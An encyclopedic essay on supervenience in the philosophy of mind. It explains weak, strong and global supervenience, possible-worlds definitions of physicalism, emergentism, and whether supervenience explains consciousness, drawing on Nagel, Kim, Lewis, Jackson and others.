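# Supervenience as a Physicalist Account of Consciousness, and Its Limits

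## Consciousness, physicalism and the idea of supervenience

One family of properties supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Since about 1970, philosophers have used supervenience to describe how the mind depends on the body and how a wholly physical world could contain conscious creatures.

### Experience

When a person stubs a toe, nerves carry a signal from the foot to the brain, the leg jerks back, and the person takes more care next time. The toe also hurts. Similarly, when a person sees a ripe tomato, the eyes and brain pick it out from the leaves around it, so that the person can reach for it and call it red, and its colour also looks a particular way. Consciousness, or experience, is the side of mental life that consists in what such states are like for whoever is in them. A phenomenal property is a property that consists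 in what an experience is like, such as the hurtfulness of a pain, and the subject of an experience is whoever has it.

The usual formula for consciousness comes from Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), which says that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". Bats find their way by sonar. A zoologist can learn how a bat's brain matches its own shrieks with the returning echoes, and can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic. According to Nagel, imagining this shows only what it would be like for a human being to behave as a bat does. The zoologist still cannot know what sonar is like for the bat, though hardly anyone doubts that it is like something. Nagel added that an account of how mental states lead from stimulus to behaviour leaves this feature out, because a robot could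 behave as people do and experience nothing. Nagel concluded that nobody yet has any conception of how an experience could be a physical process, but did not infer that the mind is something other than the body.

### Physicalism and multiple realizability

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or is nothing over and above the physical. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle, introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s, and many philosophers use the older word "materialism" for the same view. A physicalist can agree that elections, jokes and toothaches exist, but claims that none of them requires anything beyond the physical.

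Daniel Stoljar's *Physicalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) separates two questions that this claim leaves open: what makes something physical, and how everything else must be related to the physical. Roughly, physical properties are the kind that physics describes, such as mass and charge. It is harder to say how a toothache must be related to them.

In the 1950s J. J. C. Smart and others held that sensations are identical to brain processes, as water is identical to H2O. On this view, the same kind of brain process occurs wherever there is pain. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), replied that pain and hunger occur in animals whose nervous systems have little in common. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and the physical state behind the hunger differs between them, then hunger is not one kind of brain state. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional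 state of the whole organism, defined by its role in the organism's workings. Animals with different nervous systems can share such a state, much as different machines can run the same program.

Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that one mental kind can have relevantly different physical bases in different creatures. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, illustrates it with memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Some recent critics doubt that it is as common as philosophers once assumed. Their best-known case concerns ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the auditory cortex. The animals could still see, but much worse than normal ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so the physical basis of their vision may not have been so different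 from the usual one. Experience poses a further difficulty, of the kind Nagel raised, because nobody can compare how pain feels to an octopus with how it feels to a human.

These doubts concern how often multiple realization happens. A physicalist has reason to allow for it even if it turns out to be rare, since discovering a Martian with pains but no neurons would hardly show that pain is non-physical. So the physicalist wants a relation that is looser than identity but still makes the mind depend only on the physical.

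### The slogan and an example

David Lewis gives a simple example of such a relation in *Reduction of Mind* (1994). A grid of a million tiny spots, each either light or dark, forms a picture. The picture can have features that no single spot has, such as symmetry. If it is symmetrical, any other grid with the same arrangement of light and dark spots must be symmetrical too. The symmetry therefore supervenes on the arrangement of the spots, and the slogan is "no difference in the picture without a difference in the spots".

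The slogan does not hold in reverse. Someone could darken one spot on the left and its mirror image on the right, changing the arrangement but keeping it symmetrical. In the same way, if the mind supervenes on the physical, two creatures that are physically alike must be mentally alike, but two that are mentally alike may differ physically. Supervenience therefore allows an octopus to share a mental state with a human despite their physical differences, which would be impossible if mental kinds were identical to physical kinds.

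### Why "cannot" needs possible worlds

The claim that experience depends on the physical has to cover people who never existed, such as an exact physical double of someone now alive. Probably no two actual people have ever been physically alike down to the last atom. If so, the claim that no two actual people who are physically alike differ in their experience is true because no such pair exists, and it would be true even if experience depended on an immaterial soul.

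G. E. Moore (1922) saw the problem in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*. He held that if a thing is beautiful, anything exactly like it must be equally beautiful. He pointed out that this "must" would be empty if it described only what actually happens, because every beautiful thing might be unique. He also rejected the reading "must, given the laws of nature". It might be a law that anything exactly like a certain vase pleases everyone who sees it, but the pleasure would depend on the law and the viewers as well as on the vase. Moore wanted a "must" that would hold even in a universe with quite different causal laws, just as an exact copy of a yellow patch would be yellow in any universe.

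Philosophers now state such claims in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. "There cannot be a mental difference without a physical difference" then means that no physical duplicates in some range of worlds differ mentally. The range determines how strong the claim is. If it includes only worlds with our laws of nature, the claim holds with nomological necessity. If it includes every possible world, the claim holds with metaphysical necessity.

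In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), Brian McLaughlin and Karen Bennett give one example of supervenience that depends on the laws of nature and one that does not. Electrical and thermal conductivity in metals vary together by a law of nature, so that neither can differ without the other, but under other laws they could presumably vary independently. The surface area and volume of a perfect sphere also vary together, and no change in the laws could separate them. The distinction matters for the mind because even a dualist, who takes mind and body to be distinct, can accept that laws of nature tie experiences to brain states. Physicalists need the stronger claim that the tie would hold whatever the laws were, and most of the dispute about consciousness is over whether that claim is justified.

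### The base properties

The properties on which others supervene are called base properties. In Lewis's grid, they are the lightness, darkness and positions of the spots. For the mind, physicalists take the base properties from physics. Lewis leaves it to physics to list the world's fundamental properties and relations, and expects the list to include things like mass and charge. Anything fixed by the arrangement of these, such as the firing of a neuron, supervenes on them.

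Another choice is how much to include in the base. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper supervene on the arrangement of the ink, but being a dollar does not, because a perfect counterfeit has the same ink in the same places. Being a dollar also depends on who printed the bill and where. Some mental properties are similar. A hallucination and a genuine sighting could involve exactly the same brain activity, so being a hallucination does not supervene on the brain alone. Its base must include the surroundings. Physicalists usually make a narrower claim about what the hallucination is like for the person having it, which is that two people cannot differ in their visual experience without some difference in their brains.

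### From ethics to the philosophy of mind

Moore had the idea of supervenience without the word. He held that goodness depends solely on the intrinsic nature of a good thing but is not itself one of the thing's intrinsic properties. This combination of complete dependence and distinctness later made supervenience attractive to philosophers of mind. Moore found the combination puzzling and admitted that he did not know what the unconditional "must" meant.

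The word "supervenience" comes from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952), though Hare later recalled that philosophers in Oxford were already using it in the 1940s. In Hare's example, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, nobody can consistently say that St Francis was a good man but that another man who behaved the same way in the same circumstances might have differed from St Francis only in not being good. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan had written of properties that "supervene" in the 1920s, but in the everyday sense of arriving as something extra and unexpected, which is nearly the opposite of Hare's.

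Donald Davidson brought the notion into the philosophy of mind in *Mental Events* (1970), where he tried to reconcile three principles. The first is that mental events cause physical ones, as when a decision moves an arm. The second is that a strict law covers every case of causation. The third is that there are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events. These seem to conflict, because a decision that causes a movement ought to fall under a strict law. Davidson's solution was that each mental event is a physical event and falls under a physical law when described in physical terms, although no strict law connects mental kinds with physical kinds. Even without such laws, he held, mental characteristics are "in some sense dependent, or supervenient, on physical characteristics", meaning that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in a mental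 one.

Davidson insisted that supervenience does not entail "reducibility through law or definition", and cited goodness as a precedent. Suppose, for example, that we define believing there is life on Mars as saying "yes" when asked whether there is. This definition works only if the person understands English, has taken in the question and means the sound as an answer, and every attempt to define these conditions through behaviour brings in another mental term.

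Davidson's argument that the mind is irreducible concerns belief, and it depends on how beliefs are connected to other beliefs and to desires. He took the mark of the mental to be intentionality, the feature by which a belief or a hope is about something, and remarked that pains and after-images seem at first to lack it. His criterion does include them, but only because it is so loose that it also includes the collision of two distant stars, if someone describes it as the collision that happened just as Jones noticed a pencil rolling. Davidson therefore gave physicalists a way of speaking about mind in general, but his argument for irreducibility does not extend to experience without further support.

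Many physicalists adopted the language of supervenience because they hoped to say that mental properties depend only on physical properties without having to define each mental state in physical terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* calls the resulting position non-reductive physicalism.

Lewis thought the hope for supervenience without reduction was partly confused. A picture made of spots is nothing over and above the spots, Lewis argued, and it reduces to them because it supervenes on them. On this view, if the mind supervenes on the physical, it reduces in the same way. Lewis agreed that supervenience alone does not guarantee a manageable definition. A million spots allow 2 to the millionth power different pictures, and any set of those pictures, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a feature that a picture may have. All of these features supervene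 on the spots, but nearly all of them lack a description short enough to write down. Since people recognise pain and belief in one another, however, Lewis inferred that mental features must have some hidden simplicity, which it is a philosopher's job to find. Lewis conceded that the disagreement is partly about the word "reduction". It is also about whether physicalists still need to give an account of each mental state once they have said that it supervenes.

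Terence Horgan and Jaegwon Kim began to study supervenience for its own sake in the early 1980s, and found that the slogan covers several claims of different strength. Confidence in supervenience has since declined. Bennett reports wide agreement that it does not fully capture determination, the relation in which one thing makes another the way it is. For example, a circle's area and radius supervene on each other, but they cannot each determine the other. Many philosophers now prefer to speak of grounding, the relation in which one fact obtains in virtue of another.

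Two questions about consciousness remain. Suppose that no two creatures could be physically alike and differ in what their experience is like. The first question is whether this supervenience explains experience or only describes how experience and the physical go together. The second is whether parts in relation can yield one unified consciousness. Someone listening to a pianist hears the notes and sees the hands in a single experience, but the brain that sustains it consists of billions of cells. Physicalists commonly suppose that the parts of a system and the relations among them fix everything about the whole. Some panpsychists, who hold that certain fundamental physical things have experiences of their own, argue that this cannot be a complete account of a conscious mind.

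## Weak, strong and global supervenience

The slogan "no mental difference without a physical difference" can be read as comparing two people in the same world, two people in different worlds, or two whole worlds. Each comparison gives a different claim about the mind. Jaegwon Kim distinguished these claims in 1984 as weak, strong and global supervenience, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about how much they really differ.

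### Three definitions

Let M be the family of mental properties and P the family of physical properties. M(x, w) stands for all the mental properties that an individual x has in a world w, and P(x, w) for all the physical properties that x has in w.

Weak supervenience is the claim that individuals in the same world who are physically alike are also mentally alike. For every world w, and all individuals x and y in w:

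P(x, w) = P(y, w) → M(x, w) = M(y, w)

Strong supervenience is the claim that physically alike individuals are mentally alike even if they are in different worlds. For all worlds w and v, every x in w and every y in v:

P(x, w) = P(y, v) → M(x, w) = M(y, v)

Here w and v may be the same world, so strong supervenience entails weak supervenience.

Global supervenience is the claim that two worlds with the same overall pattern of physical properties have the same overall pattern of mental properties. To make "the same pattern" exact, philosophers use a mapping h that pairs each individual in w with a different individual in v and leaves nothing in v unpaired. For all worlds w and v, and every such mapping h:

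if P(x, w) = P(h(x), v) for every x in w, then M(x, w) = M(h(x), v) for every x in w

When the base includes relations, such as the distances between things, the mapping must preserve them too. Strong supervenience entails global supervenience, because if individuals that match physically always match mentally, a mapping that preserves physical properties also preserves mental ones.

Moyer (2008), in *Weak and Global Supervenience Are Strong*, explains these claims by means of functions. A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Under strong supervenience the same physical input never has two different mental outputs, which means that there is a single function f such that, for every individual in every world:

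M(x, w) = f(P(x, w))

In this sense, strong supervenience makes the mental a function of the physical. Different inputs may have the same output, so a human and an octopus can have the same kind of pain despite their physical differences. The function need not be simple, or even possible for anyone to write down. Under weak supervenience, each world has its own function, and these functions may differ, so the same brain state could accompany pain throughout one world and no feeling at all throughout another.

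Kim also gave a version of strong supervenience that uses the logician's box, □, for "necessarily":

□∀x∀F∈M [Fx → ∃G∈P (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

The formula means that, necessarily, anyone who has a mental property F has some physical property G such that, necessarily, whoever has G has F. Deleting the second box gives weak supervenience. The formula is slightly more demanding than the definition in terms of worlds, because it requires anyone in pain to have some physical property. Immaterial spirits would all be physically alike, since they have no physical properties, so the definition in terms of worlds allows them to be in pain as long as they are all mentally alike. McLaughlin and Bennett point out that the two versions become equivalent if the base also includes negative and compound properties, such as lacking mass.

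### An example with three worlds

Suppose world 1 contains two people, Ann and Bo, who are both in brain state B and both in pain. World 2 contains one person, Cy, who is also in state B but feels nothing. Ann, Bo and Cy are alike in the rest of their bodies too. World 3 is an exact physical copy of world 1, except that the copies of Ann and Bo feel nothing.

Worlds 1 and 2 together refute strong supervenience, because Ann and Cy are physically alike but only Ann is in pain. They do not refute weak supervenience, which compares only people in the same world. Ann and Bo both feel pain, and Cy is alone in the other world. The two worlds do not refute global supervenience either, because it applies only to worlds that match physically as wholes, and one of these has two people while the other has one.

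Worlds 1 and 3 do match physically as wholes. The mapping that pairs Ann and Bo with their copies preserves every physical property but not the pain, so these worlds refute global supervenience. They also refute strong supervenience, since Ann and her copy are physically alike but differ in what they feel. Weak supervenience still holds, because the two copies in world 3 both feel nothing. Weak supervenience is therefore compatible with an exact physical copy of our world that contains no conscious beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason to think it is too weak to express how the mind depends on the body.

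Worlds 2 and 3 refute none of the claims, since everyone in them is in state B and feels nothing. Refuting weak supervenience directly requires a single world containing two people in state B, only one of whom is in pain. Philosophers call this a mixed world, and the dispute over how the three claims are related is largely about whether such a world must exist if worlds 1 and 2 do.

### Individual and global bases

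Weak and strong supervenience compare individuals, so the result depends on which properties of the individual are in the base. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the dollar bill to show why philosophers sometimes compare whole worlds instead. A perfect counterfeit can match a real bill in all its ink and still not be a dollar. Being a dollar supervenes globally on the physical, because two worlds that match in every physical respect also match in their printing presses and in the history of every bill. Alternatively, one can still compare individuals but enlarge the base to include relational properties, such as having come from a particular press.

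Similar cases arise for the mind. In *Psychophysical Supervenience*, Kim (1982) describes a man and an exact physical replica of him, newly made in a laboratory. The man remembers an attack by a jet fighter in a war more than twenty years earlier. The replica has the same nightmares and vivid images but does not remember the attack, because it never happened to him. The man signs a cheque to pay off his mortgage. The replica makes the same hand movements on a blank cheque but pays off nothing, because he has neither a mortgage nor a bank account.

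In another of Kim's cases, the man sees a tree, and scientists put the replica's brain into the same state. The replica has the same kind of visual experience but sees no tree, because he has not yet left the laboratory. The man's perception is veridical, meaning that what he seems to see is really there, whereas the replica is in effect hallucinating. Light from a tree normally starts the process that ends in this brain state, but something else can produce the state without the earlier stages.

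Kim considers widening the base to include the organism's past, for memory, and its surroundings, for perception, but he prefers to keep the base inside the organism and narrow the family of mental properties. Roughly, a property is internal if a thing could have it without existing at any other time and without anything separate from it existing. Remembering an attack and seeing a tree are not internal, but being in pain and having a visual experience as of a tree seem to be. Kim holds that every internal psychological state supervenes on the organism's internal physical state at the same time.

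Philosophers and scientists also disagree about how finely to describe the base. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, accept that experience supervenes on the organisation of a system, and classify theories of consciousness by the level of organisation that is critical according to each. Their levels run from outward behaviour to an organism together with its environment.

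### Two strengths of "cannot"

Each of the three definitions can cover every possible world or only worlds with our laws of nature, and this choice determines the claim's modal strength. Suppose there is a basic psychophysical law, meaning a law that links physical states to mental ones, that anyone in brain state B feels pain. World 1 obeys this law, and worlds 2 and 3 break it. If the definition covers only worlds with all of our laws, it excludes worlds 2 and 3, so they are not counterexamples to strong supervenience.

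This is why a property dualist can accept supervenience given our laws of nature. Property dualism is the view that a conscious brain is a physical thing with non-physical properties, namely its experiences. A property dualist can agree that nobody in any world with our laws is in state B without feeling pain. The dualist adds that the law might not have held, so worlds 2 and 3, which break it, are possible. McLaughlin and Bennett remark that just about everyone accepts some version of mind-body supervenience, even those who think the mind is a separate substance.

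Physicalists need a stronger claim than this. If a creature in state B feels pain only because of a law additional to those of physics, its pain is something over and above the physical. Saul Kripke illustrated this with an image of God creating the world. If physicalism is true, God could not withhold the pain once the physical facts were in place, but if property dualism is true, God would also have to lay down the psychophysical laws. Physicalists therefore claim that worlds like 2 and 3 are impossible whatever the laws, although most qualify this to allow for worlds that contain ghosts.

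The phrase "given our laws of nature" also has two readings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes worlds that share all our laws from worlds that share our physical laws but may differ in others. If world 3 has the same physical laws and particles as world 1, it belongs to the second, larger group even though it breaks the psychophysical law. A property dualist must therefore already reject strong supervenience over all the worlds that share our physical laws.

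Moyer points out that the dualist also cannot fall back on weak supervenience over all possible worlds. If psychophysical laws could have been different, there could also have been none. In a world without them, pain could come and go whatever state the brain was in, and two people in state B might differ in what they felt. One such mixed world is enough to refute weak supervenience.

### Formal features

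Supervenience is reflexive, meaning that every family of properties supervenes on itself. For example, two people cannot differ in their pains without differing in their pains.

Supervenience is also transitive. If phenomenal properties supervene on neural states, and neural states supervene on the arrangement of particles, then phenomenal properties supervene on the arrangement of particles. This conclusion follows only for worlds where both links hold. If neural states supervene on the arrangement of particles in every possible world, but phenomenal properties supervene on neural states only in worlds with our laws, it follows only that phenomenal properties supervene on the arrangement of particles in worlds with our laws.

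Supervenience is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. The mental can supervene on the physical without the physical supervening on the mental, because things that are mentally alike can differ physically. McLaughlin and Bennett give the example of a washing machine and a paper bag, which are mentally alike because neither has any mental properties. But supervenience can also run both ways. Being in pain supervenes on being free of pain, and the reverse is also true, since two people cannot differ in one of these respects without differing in the other. Kim did describe the relation between mind and body as asymmetric, but he relied on the additional claim that the physical does not supervene on the mental. Supervenience alone does not make one family of properties more basic than another.

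### Whether the versions differ

Kim argued in 1984 that global supervenience is equivalent to strong supervenience. Bradford Petrie replied in 1987 with a pair of worlds much like worlds 1 and 2. The pair is a counterexample to strong supervenience but not to global supervenience, because the two worlds differ physically as wholes. Petrie concluded that the two kinds of supervenience are not equivalent, and Kim conceded.

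Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, agreed with Petrie's conclusion but found a mistake in the argument. Global supervenience is a claim about all possible worlds, so a pair of worlds consistent with it does not show that it is true. If that pair is possible, other worlds may have to be possible too, and one of those may refute it. They relied on a principle of isolation, that anything in any world has an exact intrinsic duplicate that exists alone in some world. By this principle, if Ann is possible, so is a world that contains only a duplicate of Ann, in state B and in pain. That world matches Cy's world physically but not mentally, so global supervenience fails. Their argument assumes that pain is an intrinsic property, which a duplicate must share.

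Paull and Sider used a non-intrinsic property to show that global supervenience does not entail strong supervenience. A thing is "accompanied" if it is red and there is something blue in its world. Two worlds with the same distribution of red and blue things also have the same distribution of accompanied things, so being accompanied supervenes globally on red and blue. It does not supervene strongly on them, because a red thing in a world with something blue is accompanied, but a red thing alone in its world is not.

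Moyer extended this kind of reasoning to weak supervenience with a principle of recombination, which holds that for any individual in one world and any individual in another, a third world contains duplicates of both. If Ann and Cy are possible, there is a mixed world in which their duplicates are both in state B but only Ann's is in pain. Weak supervenience therefore fails. Global supervenience fails too, because a mapping of the mixed world onto itself that swaps the two people preserves their physical properties but not the pain. If Moyer is right, weak, strong and global supervenience are equivalent wherever the properties are intrinsic.

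Some philosophers reject the principle. They may hold, for example, that a particle cannot have a charge without a certain field around it, so not every pair of things can exist in one world. Moyer replies that a property with such consequences for other things is not intrinsic in the relevant sense. The question is then whether pain is intrinsic in that sense. The principle also concerns metaphysical possibility, so it does not show that the versions coincide when we consider only worlds with our laws.

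Some other properties, such as being the tallest person, do supervene weakly but not strongly. Within any one world, if one person of a given height is the tallest, so is everyone else of that height. But a person who is 7 feet 11 inches tall may be the tallest in one world and not in another. Being the tallest therefore supervenes only weakly on height. Moyer argues that in every such case the property also depends on some fact about the world as a whole, which here is the height of the tallest person. Adding this fact to the base restores strong supervenience. To claim that pain supervenes only weakly on the brain, one would have to find a similar fact about a whole world on which pain also depends. The laws of a world are an obvious candidate, but they cannot be that fact if some worlds have no psychophysical laws, and Moyer finds no other candidate.

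Davidson's position depends on this dispute. If strong supervenience is true, then anyone who has a mental property also has some physical property that necessitates it, and Kim took this to imply the kind of psychophysical law that Davidson had denied. Davidson answered that he had meant only weak supervenience. Kim replied that weak supervenience is not a form of dependence, since the way mental and physical properties are correlated in one world places no constraint on how they are correlated in another. Those who hoped that the mind might depend on the physical without being reducible to it could still turn to global supervenience, but Kim thought this too weak as well. If a world differed physically from ours only in having one more ammonia molecule in Saturn's rings, global supervenience would allow it to contain no minds, because the two worlds would not be physically identical.

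Paull and Sider replied to a version of this objection in which one hydrogen atom in deep space is out of place. They argued that a similar objection applies to strong supervenience, which by itself allows a near duplicate of a person, with one brain atom displaced, to have no mind. They also argued that Kim's mindless world is probably impossible. If minds are intrinsic to people, or to some larger region that does not include the stray atom, then we can consider two worlds that contain only the corresponding regions. These worlds match physically but differ mentally, which global supervenience rules out. If minds do depend on the stray atom, they still depend on something physical, however odd the dependence.

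Philosophers have since distinguished several forms of global supervenience. The definition given above, now known as strong global supervenience, requires every mapping that preserves physical properties to preserve mental properties too. A weaker form requires only that if some mapping preserves the physical properties, then some mapping, possibly a different one, preserves the mental properties. If world 1 also contained two stones, the weaker form would allow a physical copy of it in which the stones are in pain and the copies of Ann and Bo feel nothing. Shagrir (2002), in *Global supervenience, coincident entities and anti-individualism*, argued that the weaker form is not an adequate notion of dependence. Shagrir (2013), in *Concepts of Supervenience Revisited*, concluded that strong global supervenience is the most advantageous version. Moyer recommends giving up weak and global supervenience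 altogether, arguing that strong supervenience covers the same cases for the relations philosophers are trying to understand and is more informative.

The choice between strong and global supervenience matters most for mental states that depend on a person's surroundings or past, such as seeing and remembering. If being in pain is intrinsic and recombination holds, anyone who accepts that pain weakly supervenes on the brain in every possible world must also accept that it strongly supervenes on the brain. In that case Davidson's reply to Kim would not work for pain.

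## How physicalists use supervenience, and what it leaves unexplained

Strong supervenience relates one family of properties, such as pains, to a base, whereas physicalism is a claim about everything. From the 1980s on, David Lewis, Frank Jackson and others tried to use supervenience to define physicalism as the claim that the physical facts about our world determine all the other facts. The definition needed several corrections, and many philosophers think a dualist could still accept the corrected version.

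### Duplicates of our world

A possible world is a physical duplicate of ours if it has the same physical things, with the same physical properties and relations, under the same physical laws. On the simplest definition, physicalism is true if every physical duplicate of our world duplicates it in all respects, including minds. Suppose our world were like world 1, where Ann and Bo are in pain. If world 3, its painless physical copy, were possible, physicalism would be false.

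This definition does not require everything to be identical to something physical. Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. No physical object seems to be that court, and its legal power over lower courts does not seem to be a physical property. A physicalist can accept both points, as long as any world with the same physical history as ours would have the same court with the same powers.

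The simple definition fails because physicalists usually think their view is true of our world but might have been false. They believe there are no ghosts, but most allow that there could have been. Terence Horgan imagined a world physically just like ours that also contains spirits, which never interfere with anything physical. That world duplicates ours physically but not in all respects, so by the simple definition its mere possibility would make physicalism false, even if our world contains no spirits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Physicalism* discusses this as the problem of epiphenomenal ectoplasm, where "epiphenomenal" means having no effects.

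Jackson's solution was to compare our world only with its minimal physical duplicates. A minimal physical duplicate matches our world in every physical respect and contains nothing more than it must in order to do so. It is the world that would result if someone copied everything physical and then stopped. Horgan's world is not minimal, because a world can match ours physically without containing spirits. The revised definition is:

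Physicalism is true if and only if every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate of our world in all respects.

If our world contains immaterial souls, its minimal physical duplicates lack them, so the definition correctly makes physicalism false. It does the same if, as some property dualists think, the laws linking brain and mind could have failed, because some minimal duplicates then have the same brains as our world but lack its pains. Lewis dealt with spirits differently, by leaving out worlds that contain "alien" properties, which are roughly properties that nothing in our world has and that can't be constructed from those it does have.

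Howell (2009), in *Emergentism and supervenience physicalism*, discusses John Hawthorne's problem for Jackson's version. Suppose a certain brain state brings pain with it unless a non-physical entity, a "blocker", is present. Our world contains no blockers, and neither do its minimal duplicates, so every minimal duplicate contains all of our pains. Jackson's definition therefore classifies our world as wholly physical. Yet pain would depend only loosely on the brain, since adding a blocker would remove the pain without changing the brain.

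Howell therefore proposes that physicalism is true if every physical duplicate of our world either duplicates it in all respects or contains such a duplicate as a part. A world with idle spirits meets this condition because it consists of our world plus the spirits, but a world with blockers does not, because it lacks our pains. A drawback is that physicalism is then compatible with a physical copy of our world in which the rocks have thoughts. Howell accepts this because thinking rocks in another world would make only that world strange.

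All these definitions rely on a prior understanding of "physical", which raises a dilemma that Carl Hempel pointed out. If the physical is whatever current physics describes, physicalism is almost certainly false, since current physics is incomplete. If it is whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody knows what physicalism means. Howell responds with a negative condition, that nothing in the base counts as physical if it ineliminably involves experience or representation. Physicalists need some such condition to distinguish their view from panpsychism. If electrons had experiences, and these counted among their physical properties, our experiences could supervene on the physical merely because the base already contained experience.

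### Whether a dualist could accept the definition

Nearly everyone agrees that physicalism requires everything to supervene on the physical. According to Tiehen's (2018) survey *Physicalism*, the main dispute is over whether supervenience is also enough for physicalism.

Early twentieth-century emergentism is the standard test case for supervenience definitions of physicalism. C. D. Broad held that some complex objects have fundamental properties that their parts lack. If pain is such a property, it is as basic as electric charge, although only creatures with suitable nervous systems have it, and a basic law links the nervous system to the pain. This is a form of strong emergence, in which the parts and their relations do not fix the properties of the whole without an additional law. Such emergentism is a rival to physicalism, and Jackson's definition excludes it if the law could have failed,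 for the same reason that it excludes ordinary property dualism.

Some philosophers, however, think the laws could not have been different, because a property's role in the laws is part of what makes it that property. On this view, nothing would be charge if it did not attract and repel as charge does. Jessica Wilson argued in 2005 that an emergentist can adopt this account of laws. The law linking brain and pain then holds in every possible world that has the same physical properties, so every minimal physical duplicate of our world contains our pains. The emergentist can therefore accept the definition of physicalism and still hold that pain is a fundamental, non-physical property.

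Horgan made a similar objection using Moore's theory of goodness. For Moore, two things with the same intrinsic nature must be equally good, whatever the laws of nature, but goodness is not a natural property. Goodness would then supervene on the physical as strongly as any physicalist could require, yet physicalists would reject such a property. Thomas Polger has replied that physicalists must reject Moore's property but can accept an unexplained supervenience relation.

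One defence of the definition is that these positions are incoherent. It relies on a principle, going back to Hume, that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. If pain is distinct from every physical state, then nothing physical can necessitate it. The principle is controversial, though. Kit Fine's example of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates counts against it, because any world that contains Socrates also contains the set, yet the two are distinct.

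Howell's defence is more specific. Suppose the emergentist's law is necessary because it is in the nature of physical properties to produce pain when matter is arranged in a certain way. Then these base properties are partly mental in nature, and the position is close to panpsychism. By Howell's negative condition they are not purely physical, so pain does not supervene on the purely physical. If the emergentist instead keeps the mental out of the base properties, Howell argues, the law linking them to pain is not necessary, and supervenience fails. The first half of this argument counts a power to produce pain as a mental feature of whatever has it, which an emergentist might reject.

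Melnyk (2015), in *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism*, uses three cases to argue that even the strongest supervenience is not enough for physicalism. In the first, a pain follows a neural state after a short delay, under a law that no more basic law explains. Nobody would infer that the pain is nothing over and above the neural state. The second case is the same except that the states are simultaneous. Melnyk thinks removing the delay cannot have made the pain physical. In the third, the states are again simultaneous, but the link between them holds in every possible world, not only in worlds with our laws. Melnyk sees no reason why this change should make the pain physical either.

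A defender of the definition will object to the move from the second case to the third. God could have created the neural state without the pain in the second case but not in the third, and Kripke used that impossibility to illustrate what physicalism adds to dualism. Melnyk argues that an unexplained connection remains unexplained even if it holds in more possible worlds. The dispute is therefore about whether a physicalist must explain why the mental supervenes on the physical, as well as show that it does.

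### Supervenience without determination

Simon Blackburn wrote in 1984 that supervenience is not very interesting by itself: "What is interesting is the reason why it holds". Kim raised the same concern in 1990 and developed it in 1993. He argued that the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical describes how two families of properties vary together, but not the kind of dependence that makes them do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces his list of possibilities. The physical might cause the mental, or the two might be related as parts are to a whole. The connection might lie in the meanings of mental words, as logical behaviourists thought, or in a divine plan, as Leibniz and Malebranche thought. Or it might have no explanation, as some emergentists held. Knowing only that the mental supervenes on the physical is not enough to tell which of these is correct.

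One thing can also supervene on another without depending on it at all. In Bennett's example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on the fact that Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. Because 2 + 2 = 4 in every possible world, its truth cannot vary, and so cannot vary without a difference in what Sara is wearing, even though her clothes do not make it true. A circle's radius and area are a different kind of case, because they supervene on each other but cannot each fix the other. McLaughlin and Bennett add cases like pain and freedom from pain, which also supervene on each other, though nobody is in pain because of being free of it.

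Mind and body differ from these examples because whether Ann is in pain is contingent, unlike arithmetic, and because the physical does not supervene on the mental, whereas supervenience is mutual in the case of the circle. Kovacs's *Grounding and modality* describes a relation, "proper supervenience", that excludes the awkward cases by definition. One fact properly supervenes on a set of facts if it supervenes on them, they do not supervene on it, and it does not supervene on any smaller set of those facts.

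Kovacs also questions whether the other complaints about supervenience distinguish it from relations that everyone counts as explanatory. Kim called supervenience a "surface relation" because some deeper relation is always responsible for whatever it seems to explain. But the same may be true of grounding, if facts ground one another because of the essences of the things involved. Supervenience also sometimes holds without explaining anything, but causation may too. If the world is deterministic, the Big Bang was enough to bring about everything that has happened since, including one boy's late arrival at school, yet it does not explain why he was late. Philosophers still treat causation as an explanatory relation.

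These replies weaken the general charge more than they help a physicalist about experience. If pain is a fundamental property that necessarily accompanies certain brain states, it too may properly supervene on them. The formal restrictions exclude arithmetic and T-shirts but not emergentism. Philosophers who want to exclude emergentism have looked for something to add to supervenience or replace it. Polger (2013), in *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience*, takes from Kim a general form for such proposals: a thing has a mental property in virtue of having a physical property that stands in some relation R to the mental property. The proposals differ mainly over what R is.

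### Explaining the supervenience

In 1993, Horgan proposed keeping supervenience but requiring an explanation of it. He used William Lycan's word "superdupervenience" for supervenience with an explanation a materialist could accept. Goodness as Moore understood it would not meet this requirement, because he took it as a basic fact that things alike in nature are alike in goodness. Pain as emergentists understand it would not meet it either.

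Some supervenience is easy to explain. Being water supervenes on being H2O because they are the same property. If pain were identical to a brain state, the same explanation would work for pain, but physicalists looked beyond identity because of multiple realizability. Electrical conductivity supervenes on thermal conductivity because of a law of nature, but a physicalist cannot use a basic psychophysical law to explain why pain supervenes on the brain without conceding the point to the dualist.

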